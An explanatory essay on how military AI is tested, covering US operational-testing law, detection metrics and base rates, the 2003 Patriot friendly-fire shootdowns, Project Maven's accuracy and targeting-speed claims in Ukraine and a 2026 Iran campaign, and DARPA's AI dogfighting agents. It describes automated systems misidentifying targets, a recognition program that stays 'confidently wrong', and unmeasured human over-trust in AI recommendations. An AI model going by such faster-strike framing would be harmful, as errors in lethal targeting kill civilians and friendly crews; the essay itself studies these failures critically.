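# Operational testing of military AI: what is easy to measure and what matters in use

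## How military systems are tested and what the results are meant to show

Armed forces test new equipment in two stages before they buy it in quantity. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification while engineers are still designing it. In operational testing, which comes later, testers give the system to the kind of people who will use it in war, under conditions as realistic as money and safety allow, and find out whether it helps them do their mission. They might find, for example, that a radio that transmits at full power on the bench is useless to a platoon because soldiers cannot change its battery in the dark.

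Artificial intelligence makes both tests harder. Much military AI is software that learned its behaviour from examples, and the quickest way to measure it is to run it on more examples, such as labelled photographs or a simulator. This costs little and gives an exact score that buyers can compare across suppliers. But they may learn little from the score about whether a unit with the software finds more enemy vehicles or shoots at fewer of its own aircraft. Testers need troops, a range, an opposing force and time to find that out. The public record of how armed forces handle the difference between such scores and performance in use is fullest for the United States, where Congress requires operational testing by law.

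### Who tests, and what US law requires

The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) from the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts who advise the US Defense Department, describes developmental testing as verification and operational testing as validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it does in use what the buyer intended.

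The services' test centres run developmental tests in close contact with the office buying the system, and the manufacturer runs tests of its own. Separate agencies, one in each military department, run operational tests and report directly to the chief of the service. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires these agencies to test equipment that represents what the factory will deliver, with trained operators, in the terrain and against the threats that the unit should expect to meet. A companion manual of the same date covers AI.

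Congress built this arrangement in two steps. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, a 1971 law required the Pentagon to start reporting operational test results to Congress, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to assign operational testing to field commands independent of a weapon's developers and eventual users. Each command still answered to the chief of its service, which usually wanted the weapon. Within the Pentagon, according to the Defense Science Board, oversight belonged to a deputy director of research and engineering, in the organisation responsible for developing new technology. In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who was independent of both the services and the research and engineering organisation, to advise the Secretary of Defense on whether a new system is ready for production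 and for troops. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section, the President appoints the Director from civilian life, without regard to party and with the Senate's consent, and must explain any removal to both Houses. Pentagon cuts have since shrunk the Director's staff, the operational test office.

The office draws its power from section 4171 in the U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation* chapter, which bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until it has completed initial operational testing. The Director approves the test plan and its funding in writing beforehand, and afterwards reports on whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items actually tested are effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot take its final decision on full-rate production until the defence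 committees in Congress have that report, in the same words that the Secretary received. The manufacturer's employees may help run the test only in jobs they would also do in combat. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as operational testing. The U.S. Code's *Major systems and munitions programs* section makes realistic survivability testing a further condition.

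These rules restrict production, not use. The Pentagon can field a system before the production decision, though the Director must then report to Congress "as soon as practicable". The rules also apply only to large programmes. The Defense Science Board put the threshold at more than $525 million for research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. The Pentagon's instruction extends initial operational testing to programmes that buy software through its software route, but allows a lighter event, the operational demonstration, for many rapid prototypes.

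On 18 December 2025, Congress directed the Pentagon to set up an alternative pathway for programmes that would be exempt from the requirement to hold an initial operational test. The pathway was established in section 218 of Public Law 119-60, now a note to the U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*. It covers programmes that the Secretary designates and those "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after that date. The services must collect raw data throughout development and use, and the Director may see and assess all of it. A decent case can be made for this when software changes every week, since a single large test at the end describes a version that users have already replaced. However, the Director can no longer demand a particular test plan for these programmes or withhold approval until a better one arrives.

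### What testers measure

A Department of Defense instruction defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions, so operational tests judge effectiveness by the unit's performance. Operational suitability is whether people can use the equipment and keep it working in the field, given its reliability, upkeep, safety and the training it requires.

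These judgements rely on two kinds of measure. Measures of performance describe what a system or component does, such as its response time, while measures of effectiveness describe what users achieve with it, such as the share of real targets they correctly engage.

Take a small drone with a camera and a program that raises an alarm whenever it classifies something in an image as a military vehicle. (The numbers here are invented.) Every image then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP), where the program reports a vehicle that is there; false positives (FP), where it reports one that is not; false negatives (FN), where it misses a real one; and true negatives (TN), where it rightly stays silent. The usual measures of performance follow from the counts:

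- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all images that the program gets right
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its alarms that are real vehicles
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real vehicles that it finds

Suppose the testers have 1,000 images that the developer has never seen, half of which show a vehicle. The program finds 90% of the vehicles and raises a false alarm on 5% of the empty images. The drone then flies over a district where one image in a hundred shows a vehicle, and we generously assume that both rates stay the same.

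| | Test images | Field images |
|---|---|---|
| With a vehicle | 500 | 100 |
| Without a vehicle | 500 | 9,900 |
| True positives | 450 | 90 |
| False negatives | 50 | 10 |
| False positives | 25 | 495 |
| True negatives | 475 | 9,405 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | about 95% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy has gone up, yet most of the alarms are now false, because vehicles are rarer while the software is unchanged. A program that never raised an alarm would score 99% accuracy over this district. A detection score therefore means little unless the tester also reports the mix of images behind it. The developer can make the program more cautious, which usually increases precision but lowers recall, because the program misses more vehicles.

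The measure of effectiveness here is the share of targets the crew engages. If the crew has time to check only one in five of the 585 alarms and cannot tell good alarms from bad in advance, it will look at 117 and find about 18 real vehicles. Even if it hits every one, it has engaged 18% of the targets with a detector whose recall is 90%. Whether 18% is good depends on what the same crew would have managed by watching the video unaided, so a useful test needs a comparison group. Under a 2017 statutory note in the U.S. Code, a service "may" report how a new item compares with the one it replaces, but only if the data already exist. Suitability covers matters such as whether the screen is legible in sunlight, how many hours the drone flies between repairs, and who supplies new training images when the enemy changes its camouflage.

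Testers have more practice with detection scores than with measures of how well people and systems work together. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for developing measures of the second kind. Without such a process, a tester tends to fall back on the detection score without asking whether the test measures the ability it is meant to measure (construct validity).

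### From a score to a claim about use

Someone who argues from a test result to a claim about war has to make five inferences. Each needs evidence of its own.

1. From component to whole system. The detector did well on stored photographs. On the drone it receives compressed video from a shaking camera, and it passes its findings to a map display that may put them in the wrong field.
2. From test conditions to field conditions. The photographs came from a dry training range, and the unit will fight in snow against people who hide their vehicles and build dummies. Testers need to know the operating envelope, the set of conditions within which the developer claims that the system works, and to have sampled all of it.
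3. From system output to human-machine team. What fights is the operator and the software together. A correct alarm is worth nothing if the operator has stopped reading alarms, and a false one does harm if the operator believes it.
4. From team output to mission result. The crew may confirm twice as many vehicles an hour and change nothing, because the guns are out of range or the vehicles have moved by the time the shells land.
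5. From tested version to fielded version. After the test the developer retrains the program or the unit fits a cheaper camera. The test report describes something that the unit no longer has.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links test evidence to a stated claim about the fielded system. A test score alone supports none of the five inferences, though people quote it as if it supported them all.

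### Patriot in 2003

These issues did not begin with machine learning. Patriot is an American air defence system whose radar and software track and classify objects in the sky and can fire missiles at them largely on their own. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries killed three aircrew when they shot down two friendly aircraft, which Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* identifies as an American and a British fighter. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

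Patriot succeeded on the measure its designers cared about most, which was stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), in the public summary of a classified inquiry, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was protecting. Patriot engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. The board called the missile defence a substantial success, and these results support that judgement.

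Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in those thirty days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. This is the drone's precision problem on a far larger scale. If the software had mistaken just one friendly sortie in 4,500 for a missile, crews would have seen about as many false missiles as real ones. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attack the designers had in mind, when people would have no time to deliberate, but conditions in Iraq in 2003 were different. The software mistook friendly aircraft for an attacking ballistic missile and for a missile that homes in on radars, and the human-machine team did not catch the mistakes.

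An operational test could hardly have caught these failures by counting alone. The board estimated that Patriot units had possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". If the figure was one million, the two wrongful shootings amount to a rate of one in 500,000. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/n (the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p). Showing by trial alone that the rate is below one in 500,000 would therefore take about 1.5 million trials without a failure, more than any army can afford to run.

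But testers did not have to wait for the rare disaster, because one of its causes was common. Aircraft carry a transponder that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio challenge. The Defense Science Board reported that the version in use, called Mode IV, "performed very poorly" in Iraq, and that this was no surprise because many training exercises had shown the same thing. The board was puzzled that the fault had never attracted enough support for a proper repair. The exercises had revealed the fault, but nobody both worked out what it would mean for an automatic battery under a crowded sky and had the authority to impose a delay until it was fixed.

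It is harder to say how much automation was to blame. SpaceNews presented the findings as a problem of too much autonomy, and the board did recommend more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. But it listed this third, after the identification failure and the poor data links that left a battery "very much alone", and it warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. An operator with a veto would have had little to base it on without a reliable transponder reply or a picture from other radars. The recommendation assumed that operators and the system would perform better together if the operators had more control, and that assumption needed testing as much as the automation had.

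### What learned behaviour changes

Conventional testing assumes that somebody has written down what the system must do, that the design does not change during testing, and that testers can sample the conditions of use well enough to infer how the system will perform in the rest. Patriot roughly satisfied these assumptions, but the inferences from its tests still failed. For systems with learned behaviour, the assumptions themselves are also weaker.

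A written requirement for a gun can specify its range and rate of fire. For a vehicle detector, much of the real requirement is set by the training images and by the decisions of whoever labelled them, such as whether to count a burnt-out tank or a civilian lorry with a machine gun on the back. The National Academies committee called it a fundamental and persistent challenge to know what requirements to test an AI system against. Conventional software has a milder form of this problem. Kessel Run, an Air Force software programme that was delivering new code about once a week, told the Defense Science Board that operational testers often measured it against requirements that no longer matched its users' needs.

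The design may also change after the test if the system keeps learning in the field. For this reason, the National Academies saw no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI and wanted instruments on fielded systems to track their performance. Many developers avoid part of this problem by freezing the model between releases, so that each release is a fixed version that can be tested. But a frozen model can still perform differently if its inputs change. The Defense Science Board pointed out that a change in the sensor can alter the data, and therefore the performance, even if the code stays the same.

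The weakest assumption is that the test sample represents the conditions of use. An engineer who has tested a missile motor at −20 and +40 degrees has physical reasons to expect no surprises at +10. There are few such reasons with a learned detector, which can recognise a tank on sand and on grass but miss it on gravel, and the tester may not think to try gravel. The 3/n rule above depends on trials that resemble the cases to come, and an enemy will try to prevent that by tampering with training data or designing camouflage to fool the sensor.

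How bad this is depends on the application, and the Defense Science Board compared three. Electronic warfare systems that adapt to an opponent in real time cannot have a human tester in the loop, so their makers must build in limits on what the system may do and test those limits beforehand. Systems against roadside bombs may need new versions within days or hours, so testers have to automate their work. Programs that recognise major combat vehicles change slowly, and the board judged today's test processes "generally adequate" for them because testers can measure success rates and false alarms. That judgment is true of the detector, but it doesn't cover what a targeting cell does with the detector's output.

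## Project Maven: detection accuracy and the quality of targeting

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, gives the example of five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Maven began as software that picked out objects in that video. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes much the same function today, with the software detecting and identifying objects in imagery and video and directing analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

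Most people now use "Maven" to mean Maven Smart System, a larger, map-based program for organising targeting work. The software company Palantir took it on after Google declined to renew its Maven contract in 2018. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The detector's finds appear on screen in yellow boxes. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or guns that could strike it by distance, fuel and time, order the strike, and watch the result. The system now also includes language models that answer questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

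The accuracy figures in public debate measure the detector, while the speed figures mostly measure the map and the workflow around it. That workflow can be very useful even with a mediocre detector, but its speed can also mean that a wrong identification reaches a gun crew sooner.

### The 2024 comparison with human analysts

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army headquarters that did most to develop the Smart System. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped in other environments. Developers had changed the software many times by the 2026 campaign in Iran, but War on the Rocks, writing after the campaign, still called these figures the most recent public test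 data. It also said that the Pentagon had no independent means of measuring whether the gap between Maven and the analysts had narrowed.

Even as a historical record, the two numbers are hard to interpret. "Correctly identified" could mean recall, the share of real vehicles that the software found, or it could mean the share of detected objects that the software named correctly. Neither measure includes false alarms on empty ground. The figures also come without the number of images, the type of sensor or the time analysts had for each picture.

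The 84% human score for finding military equipment presumably depends on the test, and especially on how much time analysts have. Analysts given five minutes per image set a different baseline from analysts given five seconds. Human error rates for reading handwritten digits have varied between experiments. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes three that used the same collection of digits and found error rates of 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37%.

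The comparison also scores the analyst and the software separately, although the Army uses them together. CSIS quotes an estimate from Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles are spread evenly across a day's pictures and the analysts have time to review a tenth of the pictures. At 84%, they find 84 vehicles. If the software's 60% is recall, it finds 600 vehicles in the full set, and analysts who checked every alarm and recognised 84% of the real ones would confirm 504. That is six times as many as the analysts found alone, because the software searched every picture. A buyer who rejected Maven because 60% is less than 84% would therefore have made a mistake, provided that the analysts could check every alarm.

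### Snow, jungle and a new camera angle

A detector trained on images of tanks in deserts can come to rely on the desert background as well as the tanks. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent people to Europe to help run a targeting cell, and Manson told Bateman that the early AI "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". The staff gathered more satellite images, pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and retrained the software overnight. After training on the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv, it began to detect objects.

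*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, describes a similar loss. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. These figures are second-hand and the reviewer does not define success, so they are better evidence of a large loss than of its exact size.

*A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022), a non-military study, tested two image classifiers for finding people from a drone, with and without falling snow superimposed on the pictures. Snow reduced the simpler network's accuracy from 73.1% to 58.2%, and that of a stronger design, ResNet, from 94.3% to 89.7%. Because the drops differed so much, these results give no rule of thumb for estimating Maven's accuracy in snow from its accuracy in clear weather. Testers have to measure each version of the software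 in snow, including after retraining.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study based on interviews and a visit to an exercise, reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed the algorithms getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve them. Some operators switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This is a reason to judge the human-machine team instead of the detector, since a soldier who knows when to ignore the software limits the damage from its errors. But the soldier has to notice that accuracy has fallen, which is easier on a range with known targets than in a war.

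Software may give no warning when its accuracy falls. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports 2021 remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, about a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well when the sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. With data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time. Simpson was describing a change of sensor, not a combat test, although Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions". The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so his account does not show which caused the drop in accuracy.

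The 90% in that headline was the program's confidence in its own answers, not a measured success rate. Many detectors give each answer a confidence score, which analysts can use to decide what to look at first. If the scores are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers scored at 90% are correct, and unfamiliar images should get lower scores. This program's confidence stayed high when its accuracy collapsed, so filtering out the low-confidence answers would have removed few of the errors. Simpson, who called the program "confidently wrong", worried about this more than about the accuracy, and he blamed the training data. The remedy is more varied data, but photographs of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get than photographs of pedestrians from every angle. Developers can fill the gap with artificial images, but they then need real ones to test whether the program has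 improved.

### Why most alarms over a large area are false

As in the earlier drone example, precision (the share of alarms that are real) falls as vehicles become rarer. Over a large area with few targets, the false-alarm rate therefore matters more than recall. A hypothetical detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, much better than Maven's reported figure, would have 95% precision on 1,000 test images if half of them showed a vehicle. On 100,000 field images, of which 100 showed a vehicle, it would detect 95 of the 100 and raise 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900, so its precision would be 95 / 5,090, or about 1.9%.

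In general, for recall r, false-alarm rate f and a share p of images that contain a vehicle:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When p is one in a thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so raising recall from 95% to 100% would lift precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of more than fifty, from 5% to about 0.095%.

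A defender of Maven would answer that nobody fires on a single alarm, and the Smart System's many data sources could help to rule out false ones. Suppose a radar program with the same error rates checks every place the camera program flagged, and its errors are unrelated to the camera program's. It would confirm 90 of the real vehicles and 250 of the false alarms, raising precision to 27%. A third such source would leave about 86 real vehicles and 12 false alarms, a precision of 87%. This may be the best technical argument for putting all the data on one map. But it depends heavily on the errors being unrelated, and an enemy can make them related by building a dummy with a metal skin and a heater inside, which could fool camera, radar and infrared.

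Human review works the same way. Suppose an analyst looks at all 5,090 alarms from the camera alone and recognises 84% of the real vehicles (the corps's figure, used here for illustration). The outcome then depends on how often the analyst confirms a false alarm.

| False alarms wrongly confirmed | Real vehicles confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Share of confirmations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
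| 1% | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| 5% | 80 | 250 | 24% |
| 10% | 80 | 500 | 14% |

Even a careful reviewer who lets through one false alarm in a hundred passes on 50 wrong targets. At 30 seconds per alarm, the review takes 42 hours, and hurrying moves the reviewer toward the higher error rates further down the table. The way the software presents its finds may also increase errors. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that the framing of a recommendation can predispose people to take it for granted, and War on the Rocks raises the same concern about language models that deliver fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. Neither measures how often Maven's users wrongly agree with it, and without that measurement, the assurance that "a human reviews every target" gives little indication of how many errors get through.

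The example assumes that the unit searches everywhere. If analysts already know which road an armoured column is on, they will point the detector at that road, where perhaps a third of the images show a vehicle, and most alarms will be real. Maven's precision therefore varies from search to search, even when the software stays the same.

### Staff saved and decisions per hour

The Army judged Maven by more than its detections. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps while it was developing the Smart System, assessed progress by the efficiency of targeting instead of by software milestones. Probasco recommends that other leaders also hold their teams to measures of effectiveness. Targeting is the right level to measure, but efficiency is only part of what a commander wants from a targeting cell.

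The corps took its measurements during a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised finding, identifying, prioritising and attacking targets. The exercises began with simple simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets. Probasco describes them as operational tests within the development process, and they involved typical users and real firing units, as operational tests should. However, the corps was helping to develop the system it was assessing, so the exercises lacked the separation between developers and evaluators that US law seeks for large programmes, although a contractor, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous testing alongside.

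In the best-known result, Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. If the performance was the same, the reduction in staff is very large. But Probasco does not say which aspect of performance was the same, and the 2003 cell worked in a war while the corps's cell worked on a range with practice targets. She also saw company engineers working beside the soldiers during an exercise, and it is unclear whether the 20 includes them. The result supports the claim that a small cell can now move targets through the process at a rate that once needed a very large one, but it does not show that the small cell was right as often.

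The second measure is decisions per hour. In Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, one senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Whether the 75 seconds saved matter depends on how he used them before. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, told an interviewer that before these tools people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If the software removed only the gathering, the officer could think about each target for as long as before and still decide faster. An experiment could check this by planting wrong targets in the queue and counting how many he rejects at each speed.

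Army leaders have set a much higher goal of 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour. In Probasco's account, these decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them. That makes the goal more reasonable than hitting 1,000 targets an hour, which is how a critic's essay in Noema, *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, describes it. The goal is still demanding, because with 20 people in the cell, each decision would get at most 72 seconds of one person's time. The important part of the goal is quality, and the Army has published no measure of it.

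### The 2026 Iran campaign

Maven's largest public test of speed came in the war with Iran. Central Command struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by Manson's count, about 6,000 in the first ten days. War on the Rocks cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, finds no precedent in modern US history for precision strikes at this rate, and says AI "seemingly" enabled them.

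That caution is justified because a first-day total has several causes. Air campaigns usually open with strikes on fixed sites that planners have studied for months, and the number struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within reach. The public totals do not separate targets that Maven found from those already on a list. Accounts of the language model's role also differ. War on the Rocks writes that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through the Smart System, to generate and prioritise the 1,000 targets. Manson told Bateman that the language models were speeding up the process that leads to a decision, not finding targets in imagery.

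The comparisons with earlier wars do not agree either. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Smart System, while War on the Rocks says the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003, which also predated the system. The two comparisons cannot describe the same quantity. CSIS may mean the number of targets a staff could process, which matches other claims about the software. According to GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. This capacity is far above the average number of strikes a day in Iran.

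The figure of 5,000 targets a day is also hard to reconcile with the claim about staff. Twenty people working twelve hours each have 240 hours a day, or less than three minutes of one person's time per target. Central Command surely has more than 20 people on the job, but then the saving in staff is smaller. Agence France-Presse's *War, accelerated* (2026) describes Maven as compressing the chain from detection to strike from hours to seconds. This presumably refers only to the steps that the software performs, since completing the entire chain in seconds would leave no time for anyone to examine the evidence. GZERO Media reports Manson's concern that the speed of the process is eroding the ability to cross-check, even though commanders still make the final decision.

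CSIS is more favourable, arguing that because users can validate the AI's labels on screen, the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But it gives no data on how often users reject a label, or how often they are right to do so. The rejection rate would be one of the most useful statistics the Pentagon could release. If analysts rejected 30% of labels on the first day and 2% on the tenth, either the software had improved or the analysts had stopped checking, and a sample of strikes with known outcomes would show which.

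A count of targets struck also does not measure harm to civilians, since it goes up by one whether the missile hits a launcher or a lorry. In March 2026 an apparent US strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls. The incident was still under investigation when Lawfare wrote about it, and claims that Claude was partly to blame were speculation, so the strike is not evidence for or against Maven's accuracy. A detector might label a building correctly without showing who is inside. The cell depends for that information on the map's no-strike markings for schools and hospitals, which somebody has to keep up to date and which an accuracy score for objects does not cover.

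Mistaken strikes happened long before militaries used language models, so a fair assessment of Maven would compare the number of mistaken strikes per target in cells with and without it. The public record of the Iran campaign is not sufficient for that comparison.

### What speed is worth

Speed can make strikes on moving targets more accurate, as well as more numerous. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes. If a correct identification reaches the gun crew after the launcher has left, the shells will miss it and may hit whoever is there by then. Manson reports that in Ukraine, Ukrainian forces sometimes attacked a target within seconds of the Americans finding it. The older process could also introduce errors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and every transfer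 was an opportunity to mistype a coordinate.

Speed can also decide whether a defender survives. Bateman suggests that AI-assisted targeting might give Taiwan and its allies an extra month or two against a Chinese invasion, and that this could justify some of the risk. Manson has heard a related argument from people in the US military, who would accept more errors at sea, in an area that civilian ships have had time to leave, than in a city. This seems right, and it means no single level of accuracy is good enough everywhere, because the same rate of false alarms could waste a few missiles in an empty strait but kill families in a town.

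Faster targeting does not make a target worth hitting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that AI significantly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran, but that this did not lead to strategic success. It would be unfair to blame a targeting tool for a war's strategy. But if commanders judge the tool by how much it increases the number of strikes, that number can rise every day without bringing the war any closer to its aims. Bateman recalls that body counts once misled the Pentagon in this way.

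The Army could use exercises like Scarlet Dragon to test whether faster targeting leads to more errors. The organisers place the practice targets themselves, so they know what is there. They could add dummies, civilian vehicles and a school that is missing from the map, give the same area to one cell with Maven and another without it, and vary the time allowed. Counting correct strikes, wrong strikes and targets that escaped would show how many extra errors, if any, come with each minute saved.

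## AI fighter pilots: from simulated dogfights to the X-62A aircraft

Unlike Maven's software, which recommends targets to people, the software in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme flies the aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, started ACE in 2019 to develop AI that pilots would trust in combat. It chose dogfighting, which is close-range combat between fighter aircraft, as the test problem. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the school's chief test pilot says that the purpose was to start testing AI in the air, and that anyone who sees only a dogfighting machine "misses the point". The programme's best-known result is still the score of a simulated dogfight.

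### Five wins in a simulator

In the AlphaDogfight trials, a preliminary contest for ACE, eight teams wrote AI agents, programs that read the state of a fight and move the aircraft's controls. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from inside the Johns Hopkins University laboratory that built the simulator. In the final in August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The agent usually won with an accurate shot as the two aircraft first met, and Banger survived these early passes only in the fifth fight.

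Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed's agent, set out the rules. The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose, at a rate that depended on the distance d in feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

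The damage rate was 1 at a range of 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or its altitude fell below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no loser after 300 seconds was a draw. The simulator rewarded agents only for damage, but Lockheed added other rewards to speed up learning.

The simulator also gave the agents information that no fighter pilot has: the opponent's exact position, velocity, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor noise. A real aircraft has to work most of this out from radar and other sensors, which can lose a target or show one that is not there. Early simulations left out the strength of the airframe. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that these simulations had no rules on how "not to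 break the airplane", and that his team added them before live flights.

Sources disagree about whether the contest was fair to Banger, the human pilot. DeMay and colleagues designed his display to match the information that the agent received. In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, four Air Force officers (Browne, Harp and colleagues) object that he lacked the agent's informational advantages. His headset showed the range and closing speed, but he had to read them, while the agent received the numbers directly. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the other agents, adds that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality or take the head-on shots that won the match.

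Five fights are also a small sample. Even if they were independent, five wins out of five are compatible at 95% confidence with a true win rate as low as 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The score is also a poor guide to which agent is better, since Lockheed's agent beat a weapons-course graduate 5 to 0 but lost heavily to Heron's. DeMay and colleagues concluded that AI agents could surpass human experts. That is fair for this simulated game, which they acknowledge was unrealistic because the agents had perfect information.

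### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA had planned to test the agents on small drones before full-size jets. It skipped the drones because the Test Pilot School had the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) puts the time saved at a year or more. Testing an agent for such an aircraft is a loop of five steps:

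1. Simulation. Engineers train agents in simulated fights and keep the best. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, from one of the companies that supplied agents, describes millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents.
2. Hardware in the loop. Engineers run the agent on the kind of computer that the aircraft carries, while a simulator supplies the inputs and receives the commands. This can expose delays and wiring or format errors that a desktop simulation hides.
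3. Flight with safety pilots. The crew takes off by hand, flies to the test area and switches the agent on for one engagement at a time. A pilot can switch it off at any moment.
4. Software revision. Engineers compare the flight with the simulator's prediction, then correct the agent, the model of the aircraft or both.
5. Reflight. The crew flies the new version. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that its team could update an agent and fly it again within hours.

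ACE shared the first campaign, 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, with an Air Force project on longer-range combat. A real jet flew against simulated opponents. Testers call this mixture live, virtual and constructive testing, where live means real people in real equipment, virtual means real people in simulators, and constructive means simulated forces. An agent can fight in a real jet this way without the risk of hitting anyone. DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without saying how large they were.

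DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that ACE had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by September 2023. (Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 flights came before the dogfights with crewed aircraft.) The team revised the software quickly, changing about 4,800 lines per flight on average, so the flights tested a series of different programs and cannot count as 21 trials of one AI pilot.

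That September the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Hefron declined to give the results because they were classified. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in 2024 and called the contest "roughly an even fight".

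Even this test was far from a whole combat mission. Browne and colleagues point out that the opposing aircraft sent the agent an uninterrupted feed of high-quality information, and that the agent could not take off, set up the fight, return to base or land. An Air Force press release claimed that nobody touched the controls during Kendall's flight, but the service corrected it after Browne and colleagues asked.

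### Turning safety rules into constraints

Engineers could not prove mathematically that a learned agent would obey safety rules, so the ACE team had to train and test for compliance. According to DefenseScoop, agents had to stay within the aircraft's flight limits, avoid the ground and other aircraft, follow training rules, and observe weapons zones and clear lines of fire.

A tester can check a safety rule only after someone has turned it into a numerical condition. "Do not fly too close" might become a requirement to keep at least a minimum distance from the other aircraft throughout the flight. "Do not break the airplane" might become upper and lower limits on the load factor, which is the force on the aircraft in multiples of its weight. The tester can then count breaches and record how close the agent came to the limits when it stayed within them.

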